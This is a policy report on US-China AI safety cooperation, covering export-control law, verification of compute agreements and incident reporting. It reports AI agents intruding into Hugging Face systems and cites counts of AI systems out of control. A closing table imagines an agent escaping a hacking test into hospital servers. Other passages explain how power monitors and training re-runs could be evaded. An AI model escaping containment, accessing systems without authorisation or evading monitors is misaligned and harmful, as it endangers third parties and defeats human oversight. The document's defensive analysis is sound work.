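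Open weights can help defenders too, as a model from the Chinese company Z.ai did in the Hugging Face incident. A ban on releasing capable models would deny them to companies under attack as well as to criminals. A narrower agreement could cover only models that give substantial help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, but the two governments would first have to agree on how to test for those abilities.

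## Legal rules that separate open from restricted research

A scientist who thinks a safety method is worth sharing with a rival state must still obey export rules, most of which officials wrote for other technologies. Under American rules, the legality of sharing depends mainly on whether the scientist intends to publish and what kind of item is shared. China also controls technology exports, but its newest restrictions apply to travel by people who know the technology.

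### Fundamental research in the United States

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting technology from universities. A National Academy of Sciences study found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and open science. In September 1985, Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*.

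The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It sets a government policy of leaving the products of this research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency should classify the work, preferably before awarding the grant.

This protection covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it excludes a company's private work. It also allows any restriction that a statute provides for. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described academics' relief at the directive but warned that it contained a loophole. The Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in a 2010 memo, in which Under Secretary Ashton Carter called classification the "only appropriate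 mechanism" of control, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), apply a similar idea to companies as well. BIS's rule *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts results that researchers intend to publish. A sponsor may check a draft for patentable ideas or its own secrets without ending the exemption. But the regulations can apply to a result once a researcher or company decides to keep it proprietary.

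BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. The *Code of Federal Regulations* (2018) also allows authors to send a manuscript intended for publication to foreign co-authors and reviewers.

The exemption covers what the research produces, but not controlled software or technology supplied for it. Some universities read the exemption more narrowly. University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* advises staff that it does not cover research outside the United States or collaboration with parties on government blacklists, though the rule contains neither exception. A cautious university may therefore refuse a joint project that the law would allow. In summer 2026, SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, still quoted the same rule, and Oklahoma State University still applied the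 exemption.

### When a conversation counts as an export

Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing is sent abroad. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". For this purpose, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

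A release occurs only if the recipient learns something about the technology. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology isn't one. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs but people can't easily read.

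Exporting an item covered by the regulations does not always require a licence. It depends on whether the item belongs to a category on the Commerce Control List, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. BIS can also impose a licence requirement for a particular item by sending a company a private "is informed" letter.

Suppose an American laboratory develops a method for training agents to stop when stuck. The researchers write a paper on it but keep their training code for a commercial product. The table shows how the rules would apply to different ways of sharing the work.

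| What the researchers do | How the export rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Publish the paper | Exempt, whoever reads it |
| Send the draft to a Chinese co-author | Exempt, if they intend to publish it |
| Teach a visiting Chinese engineer in California, using the unpublished source code | A deemed export to China |
| Email the same code to Beijing | An ordinary export to China |
| Let the visitor run a compiled copy in California without seeing the source code | Not a deemed export |
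| Publish the source code a year later | Exempt from then on |

The private lesson would probably not need a licence, because general code for training language models does not normally fall within a listed category. But the laboratory would have to check the engineer's employer and intended use, and BIS could suddenly require a licence by sending it a letter. None of this would apply if the laboratory put the code online, where anyone, including the engineer, could read it.

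### Model weights and the June 2026 suspension

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have added a category for model weights to the control list. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation". As the Harvard essay explains, Commerce therefore had no ready category for weights when it decided to restrict a particular model a year later.

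On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and was available to fewer customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. S&P Global (2026) reported that Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not easily tell American users from foreign ones at that scale. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

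According to a later Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026), the government was reacting to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a workaround. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Commerce whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. If they did, the order did little to keep that ability from a rival.

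Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations at first, and Anthropic planned to work with the government on adding foreign partners.

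The order's legal basis is doubtful. A user who sends questions and receives answers never sees the weights or source code, so calling this a release is a considerable stretch, according to the Harvard essay. Commerce could argue that distillation lets users extract the technology from the answers. But people can also reverse-engineer source code from object code with enough effort, and the rules do not treat access to object code as a deemed export. The objection to the order is weaker for employees who work directly with the weights, since giving someone the weights probably is a release. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

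The order's breadth mattered as much to safety research as its length. Commerce had cited a rule on military intelligence in a few named countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. So it shut out British evaluators as well as Chinese ones, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards.

The government can still issue such letters. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that this one had rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He expected more rules on releasing frontier models, and said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit the models' spread.

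### The narrowed Science and Technology Agreement

The United States and China have had an agreement on scientific cooperation since 1979. On 13 December 2024, they renewed it for five years, backdated to August 2024. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reported that the new version covers only basic research. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in a Chinese state magazine, reported that it excludes work on critical and emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that an American official gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what the agreement still covers.

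Earlier versions of the agreement also encouraged cooperation between universities, but the new one covers only work between governments. Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy, in CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, thought it unclear whether this would affect scientists in practice. The change does not prohibit two universities from writing a joint paper on AI safety, but they can no longer cite the agreement as a sign of official approval. Two government laboratories that wanted to study AI safety together would need a separate arrangement.

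The United States also obtained a clause against arbitrarily detaining scientists or banning them from leaving a country because of work under the agreement. The clause gives AI researchers little protection because the agreement does not cover AI.

### Chinese limits on technology, data and travel

China lets some technologies be exported freely, requires a licence for others and bans the export of the rest. Since 2020, the technologies that need a licence have included some AI, such as personalised recommendation systems based on data analysis. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds controls on data leaving the country, which are stricter for data that officials class as important. Seligsohn and Kennedy write that the law has made Chinese data harder to work with. A Chinese laboratory could therefore be free to describe a safety test but need approval to send abroad the user records it used.

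A State Council regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 allows the commerce ministry and other departments to bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country for breaking rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives no maximum length for this ban, although other bans in the same article last from six months to three years. Officials must normally explain the ban in writing and say how to challenge it, but they need not do so if an explanation could affect national security.

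The regulation does not require every researcher to get permission to travel. In *841 号令深度解读*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, Song and Guan (2026) found no new general requirement to get approval before leaving China. They expected the regulation to overlap with rules on export control, technology trade and data security in cross-border projects. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control centre, considered in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) that the regulation gives exit bans a clear legal basis. It noted reports that in March, while Meta was trying to buy the AI company Manus, China had already barred the company's head from leaving the country.

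Chinese officials also appear to restrict some AI researchers who have broken no rule. In May 2026, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank. By September, some AI and chip executives' spouses and children also needed approval, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither establishes how many researchers the restrictions cover.

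These limits affect proposals for joint technical groups, because the engineers who know most about Chinese frontier models may be the least free to attend. They can still publish their work, and Alibaba and DeepSeek have publicly released the weights of many models, but some of the companies' staff reportedly need permission to fly to a conference. In both countries, then, researchers may find it easier to publish their work than to discuss it privately with a foreign colleague.

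### How far the rules match the three tests

Publication status is a rough guide to what a rival would gain, and officials can easily check whether a method is in print. But the American exemption also covers work that researchers only intend to publish, which the rival may not yet have. The first paper on a powerful training method could be exempt even if it has large capability spillover. The regulations could also cover unpublished code that checks how much computing power someone has used, despite that code having almost no spillover.

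The rules come closer to a test of relative power, because officials consider the destination, the recipient and possible military use. However, the rules classify a deemed export by the recipient's nationality or residency, which is weak evidence of where the knowledge will end up. Sharing controlled research with a Chinese citizen who spends an entire career at an American university without obtaining permanent residency is treated as an export to China.

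The publication rules treat a method that would prevent an accident in both countries no more leniently than one with only a commercial use. If the researchers need a licence, officials could at least weigh the benefit of preventing the accident against the strategic risk of sharing the method. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through that process, and the letter to Anthropic did not.

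Bucknall and colleagues noticed a similar gap in the guidance for researchers. Academics may have to check a collaborator's identity and military links, whether the research could be misused and whether the control list covers it. Companies also face rules on foreign investment. Few of these procedures "focus on technology-specific nuances", so they do little to help decide whether one AI safety method is riskier to share than another. Bucknall and colleagues based this on their contacts with AI experts rather than a full survey of the rules, and took no position on whether existing safeguards are sufficient.

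American law already makes finer distinctions for some other technologies. The *Code of Federal Regulations* (2024) keeps export controls on computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame, even after someone posts them online. Some published encryption software also stays controlled unless it meets extra conditions, which could affect verification tools that use encryption to keep data confidential. Officials could write similar rules for AI, such as treating a ready-to-run tool for drawing out dangerous abilities differently from a paper that explains why such tools work. They would have to define the tool narrowly, since safety researchers use the same software to test whether a model is dangerous.

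## Joint research on verifying AI agreements

Western researchers probably recommend verification for joint work between rivals more often than any other technical area, mainly because capability spillover is usually low. Confirming a claim, such as how much computing power went into a training run, need not improve the model.

The other reason is that a government is more likely to trust an inspection tool's results if its own engineers helped design the tool and know how it works. A government that receives a finished tool from its rival cannot be sure what else the tool does. Bucknall and colleagues therefore argue that cooperation should begin with the most basic components, because a flaw there can undermine every check that relies on them. Joint design also makes it easier to fit a tool to both countries' existing equipment.

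They note formal verification as one exception to the low spillover. This method uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, and it could reveal properties of the system that its developers did not know about. But they consider current methods inadequate for language models.

### Checking a declared training run

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second, where an operation is a simple piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The developer says the chips averaged 40% of that speed, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the run took:

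10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

| Declared fact | What an inspector must learn | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | How many chips worked on the run | What the owner's other chips are doing, if the rules exempt that work |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second | The type of chip and its top speed | The chip's detailed design |
| 90 days | When the chips were busy | The content of the computation |
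| 40% utilisation | How much of the top speed the chips reached | The code that made them efficient |
| The run produced this model | That repeating parts of the run gives matching results | The weights and the training data, which only a secure computer needs to read |

The inspector may need even less than this. If the two states agreed on a limit of 10²⁶ operations, utilisation would not matter, because these chips could perform only 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at full speed. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁵, the inspector would need to know only that utilisation stayed below 64%.

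None of this helps if the developer has a second data centre that it did not declare. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, therefore divide the inspector's work into four tasks:

- Confirm that the declared computation took place as described.
- Confirm that the models, data and code comply with the rules.
- Confirm that the declared data centres did no other large job.
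- Confirm that there are no large hidden data centres.

A cheater needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest one. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually cover all four tasks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and staff interviews.

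The layers that rely on people need little new technology, and they work better when AI projects involve many people. Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini models listed 1,254 contributors, any of whom might reveal a violation. But a state could confine a violation to a few loyal people, and the number of potential witnesses will fall if AI takes over more of the research.

The six layers mainly cover work that uses thousands of chips for months. A small team could retrain an existing model to help with weapons at well below that scale.

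### Accounting for chips and data centres

Chip accounting would start at the factory:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identifier and enters it in a register with its owner and location.
2. Owners report every sale or move until the chip's destruction.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips to confirm that they are where the register places them.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed introducing these steps in phases, beginning with the register. Only one to three companies in the world carry out many of the stages of making advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips fairly easily. The millions already sold would be harder to track, though Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace many of them.

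An inspector who has found the chips still needs to know how they are being used. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip fails to respond in time, it may be in use for undeclared training. The inspector learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

A chip's electricity use can also reveal undeclared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The chip was permitted only to answer queries or sit idle. A program learned the electrical patterns of those two states and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. Running continuously, it caught all 188 episodes in which training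 alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is good for one chip, but across 10,000 chips it would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. Kimpson's model was also far smaller than commercial models, and the test did not include an operator who adjusted the disguise to evade the monitor. If the recordings of permitted work are incomplete or the operator has corrupted them, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed.

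Two earlier studies used programs trained on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Kimpson reports that these programs identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but that detection fell as low as 43% against one disguise that was not among the examples.

### Signed records from the chips

Hardware attestation uses the chip itself to produce evidence. In outline, it works as follows:

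1. The manufacturer builds a secret cryptographic key into the chip, where the owner cannot read it.
2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot prevents it from running any system software that the agreed authority has not approved.
3. The approved software records which code and data the chip used and what result it produced.
4. The chip signs the record with its key, and the inspector checks the signature.

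A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties agree on a program, run it on each other's private data and see only the result. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions. The British AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated how to use it for a private evaluation. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers the existing technology probably good enough to start with commercial models. It may not protect state secrets, because it was not built to resist a determined attack by a great power.

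That caution is well founded. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices could avoid some of this difficulty. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimate that engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months of focused effort. New security features inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

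*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for one such device, for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a hash of everything that passes through, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. The inspector keeps the hashes and the developer keeps the data. Later, the inspector can pick a hash and require the developer to deliver the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

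Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is meant to stop the developer from secretly getting the results of a forbidden computation out of the building, though it would not directly prevent the computation. It works only if someone also guards against hidden cables and transmitters.

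### Re-running part of the computation

An inspector can also check a declared training run by repeating some of it:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records the data and settings it used between one save and the next. It gives the inspector a hash of each file.
2. After training, the inspector chooses some of these intervals at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust loads the weights from the start of each chosen interval and repeats the training.
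4. The computer compares its result with the weights the developer saved at the end of the interval.

The two sets of weights may differ slightly because not all chips round numbers the same way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar protocol for customers of AI companies. That protocol uses the hashes to detect tampering, then accepts numerical differences below a set threshold.

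Random sampling reduces the computation needed for verification. If a fraction p of the intervals is false, then k random checks find at least one false interval with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose the developer in the example divided its run into 10,000 intervals and falsified 1% of them. Checking 300 intervals would detect the fraud about 95% of the time. These checks would require 3% of the original computation, which 300 chips could complete in 90 days. But if the developer falsified only one interval, the same 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it.

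This arithmetic holds only if repeating a false interval always exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fabricate convincing records of training that never happened, so researchers need to develop further tests.

The two states would also need a computer that both of them trust. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two states would build, maintain and guard together. The developer's side could limit how much information leaves the building, and the inspector's side could make sure that the equipment works as agreed. Harack and colleagues list planning how to build such a centre as a task for future research.

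Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes smaller trials that two companies have begun. Amodo itself, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system for re-running computations on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is operating servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo mentions no Chinese partner in either project.

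### Proofs about training data

A developer might want to prove that its model did not learn from detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens. Before training, it would give the inspector a hash of the whole dataset. Re-running random intervals of the training would then provide evidence that the model learned from that dataset. A program in the neutral data centre would search the data for forbidden material and report only whether it had found any. The inspector would not see the data, and the developer would not see the list of forbidden material, which could itself be dangerous.

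The developer can more easily show that it used a dataset than that it used nothing else. Baker and colleagues expect their methods to verify compliance with a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily with a rule about all of it, since breaking a rule about all the data might take very little computing power. In the example, the 10,000 chips would complete 0.1% of the run in about two hours. These proofs are therefore better suited to claims about most of a dataset than to a promise that it contains no dangerous material.

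### Inspection as espionage

Bucknall and colleagues warn that engineers may need detailed knowledge of how a chip works to design a monitor for it. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also see the security systems that protect them, which would help someone planning a theft or attack.

The Open Skies Treaty offers a partial solution. Its members agreed to let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. For AI, the two states could agree on a power sensor that takes readings just detailed enough to distinguish training from permitted work. Engineers would first have to find out how coarse the readings could be and still show the difference.

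### Backdoors in shared tools

A rival that helps build a verification tool could hide a backdoor in it and use it to fake compliance or collect secrets from the other side's data centres. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and offering large bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Open development also has a legal advantage, since American export rules exempt most published code.

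Bounties may not persuade everyone who finds a flaw to report it. According to Baker and colleagues, companies rarely offer more than $100,000 for even a critical hardware vulnerability. A way to cheat on an AI treaty could be worth far more to an intelligence agency, which would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

Publishing a design also does not prove that a factory followed it. Harack and colleagues write that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Baker and colleagues therefore want both countries to use the same simple devices, oversee their manufacture, scan them and take apart a random sample. They would also physically limit what data each device could send.

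Taking devices apart works better against large-scale cheating than against spying. If a rival had altered 1% of 10,000 devices, opening 300 at random would reveal at least one alteration about 95% of the time. But a spy might need to alter only one device, which the same sample would have a 3% chance of including. Limits on what the devices can transmit matter more for preventing spying.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. Their device sends its hashes to the inspector through an optical fibre, and a passive splitter diverts part of the light to the developer, who can check that only the hashes are leaving. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to a digital coin flip so that neither can control the outcome. The design is a promising answer to hidden flaws in a processor, although both sides would still have to inspect the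 cables and splitters.

### Whether to build the tools before an agreement

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the American government to support work with other countries on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

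The signatories feared that automating AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control the results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes them as saying that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted governments to be able to slow down later if they chose to. They did not ask anyone to pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favour a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides.

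Critics can object that verification research is pointless without an agreement to verify. Trump opposes international regulation of AI, and the two governments have not agreed on any limits on training. Without an agreement, joint research could expose details of each country's data centres and produce tools that nobody uses. Harack and colleagues partly agree, writing that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable unless governments have the political will to install verification equipment.

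They reply that governments are more willing to consider a deal when they can check it. Late in the Cold War, new ways to verify missiles widened the options for arms control and eventually made possible the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues credit such work with helping later arms control agreements. In both cases, however, the two governments were already negotiating over the weapons concerned, so these precedents are less reassuring for AI.

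A better argument for joint research is that verification takes years to prepare. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. A major accident might persuade governments to act much sooner than that. Baker and colleagues note that states cooperated quickly after the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. If the same happened with AI, governments that had done no research would have to rely mainly on intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance.

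Some of the tools would be useful even without limits on AI development. A customer could check which model was answering its questions, and an outside auditor could examine a company's model without being able to copy it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could verify how foreign buyers use its chips instead of banning sales to whole countries. Chinese companies might then gain access to better hardware, although Beijing would have to accept American monitoring inside Chinese data centres.

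These uses justify work on general tools, such as secure computers and methods for re-running a computation. The case is weaker for tools that can check only one rule, because nobody knows which rules governments will want. Amodo, which has a commercial interest in this work, says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most. American and Chinese engineers could still test the general tools together on a small cluster with no secrets on it, taking turns hiding a computation for the other side to find.

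## Safety protocols, incident reporting and shared infrastructure

Two governments can agree on written protocols long before they have the tools to inspect each other's data centres. Bucknall and colleagues considered such protocols low-risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Writing down established practice does not produce new training methods, so it has little capability spillover and hardly changes the balance of power. Drafting a protocol also does not require access to each other's models, which leaves little opportunity for sabotage.

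These advantages depend on how detailed the protocol is. A rule that developers must test a model's hacking ability before release reveals almost nothing. If the rule also listed the tests, the tools the model may use and the score that should cause alarm, it would reveal to a rival a good deal about what the other side's evaluators can do. Bucknall and colleagues think protocols suit governments especially well when they specify outcomes rather than actions. For example, a rule that no agent may reach the internet without permission lets each country choose its own software and keep it private. But outcomes are harder to check. An inspector can easily see whether a company has installed a filter, but not whether the filter will stop future agents.

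### Company safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer sets out how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models, how much risk it considers unacceptable and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. Several developers had published frameworks by early 2025. According to Bucknall and colleagues, 13 more agreed to publish theirs by the French summit of February 2025, as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul. In China, a think tank under the industry ministry released voluntary safety commitments that several leading Chinese developers signed.

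Companies wrote the frameworks themselves. Bucknall and colleagues think governments could help by setting criteria for judging the frameworks and making sure companies keep their promises. American and Chinese officials could compare how their companies define an unacceptable risk without seeing any company's test results.

The Seoul deadline has passed, so the main question in 2026 is whether companies follow their frameworks. Six American companies have since made new promises in a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to on 3 December. By the end of December, they are to form internal teams, hire external auditors to monitor model safety and announce how they will introduce internal controls, including some to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways,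 as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

No Chinese company is among the six, and the two governments have not publicly linked the American and Chinese commitments. The AI passages from their September texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, do not mention company frameworks.

### What counts as an incident

Governments need a common definition of an AI incident before they can compare records or warn each other. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases rely on news articles and so miss incidents that companies keep private. The totals also depend heavily on the definition. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, cites a Stanford count of 362 AI safety incidents in 2025. It also cites CLTR, a British organisation that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems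 out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July. If every case in July had required a notice, officials would have received about ten a day.

Experts interviewed by VOA suggested narrower triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger could produce a warning before an escaped agent does much damage, but it would also cover trivial intrusions, which Chan's would exclude. With Chan's trigger, the warning might come too late to protect the hospital.

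Neither trigger would cover an error that reportedly occurred in spring 2026. According to Wang's summary of a CNN report, American military intelligence used a chatbot to analyse a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the report. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is accurate, a chatbot's ordinary factual error brought the two militaries close to a confrontation without any AI system escaping or breaking into anything. The United States would also have had reasons not to report the error, since a notice would have revealed the planned raid and a weakness in its intelligence work.

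The definition must also cover cases where a developer does not know what its own system is doing. Hugging Face disclosed July's intrusion before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the Chinese government would have known about the attack before the US government knew there was anything to report. A useful procedure would therefore let the state under attack ask whether an agent belongs to one of the other country's companies, and set a deadline for the answer.

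### The proposed dialogue and the agreed channel

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) proposes a standing arrangement in which the United States and China would agree on definitions, routinely share information about risks and domestic rules, notify each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. The proposal would introduce these parts in phases.

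Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that the two countries can keep talking if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. They would leave military AI problems in the physical world to existing defence channels, including a telephone link between the two militaries. The cargo ship error would probably belong in those channels. In September the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

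The governments have publicly settled much less about the AI channel. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, noted that the White House text did not specify which agencies would run the channel or how it would work. Before the summit, Bessent named uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors among the risks under discussion. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

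Three days later, Donald Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, noted that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that another round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published any results from it by early December.

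The two governments have also not announced a shared definition of an incident or a procedure for reviewing one. Triolo told VOA that each government would need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to it before the two could notify each other. The American accord does not obviously create such a system, because the milestones CNA lists include auditors and controls but no duty to report to the government.

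The dialogue is also part of the trade talks. According to United Daily News, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, and officials prepared the next one within the trade framework. This gives the subject senior attention, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the dialogue. There is some precedent for this in the 2024 Geneva talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that Chinese officials there dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

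### An invented notice about an escaped agent

Suppose an American laboratory's agent escapes from a hacking test at 02:00 and enters the servers of a Chinese hospital group. The laboratory discovers this at 09:00 and tells the US government. The table shows what a draft notice might contain and what officials could send.

| Field | Draft entry | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and status | Began at 02:00; agent still active | Send | Beijing needs to know whether to act at once |
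| Intent | No person ordered the intrusion | Send | Makes retaliation less likely |
| Systems entered | Four servers at the hospital group | Send | The hospitals can disconnect them |
| Traces | Network addresses and account names the agent is using | Send | Defenders can find and block it |
| Copies | No sign that it has copied its weights | Send | Shows whether shutting down the laboratory's servers is likely to stop it |
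| Contact | Duty engineer; next update in two hours | Send | Lets the two sides work together |
| Model | Unreleased; solves 60% of the laboratory's hacking tests | Send only "can exploit software flaws without help" | The name and score reveal how advanced the laboratory is |
| Escape route | Unrepaired flaw in common network software | Withhold until repaired | Others could use the flaw |
| Detection | An engineer noticed an unusual bill | Withhold | Reveals a gap in the laboratory's monitoring |
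| Agent's records | Full log of its reasoning and actions | Withhold | Could reveal test methods and other weaknesses |

The hardest decision is whether to disclose the flaw the agent used to escape before it is repaired. If the agent is using the same flaw to break into more hospitals, people could die while officials wait for a repair. Officials could instead send only instructions for blocking the attack, but a skilled engineer might work out the flaw from them.

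Leaving out a field does not always keep the information secret. If the notice arrives at 10:00, Beijing will know that the Americans took up to eight hours to discover or report the intrusion. Even the shortest warning reveals that an American laboratory has an agent capable of breaking into a hospital's servers. Guest and Williams worried about this kind of disclosure in expert dialogues. Regular reports of minor incidents might reduce the problem, because a single notice would then stand out less.

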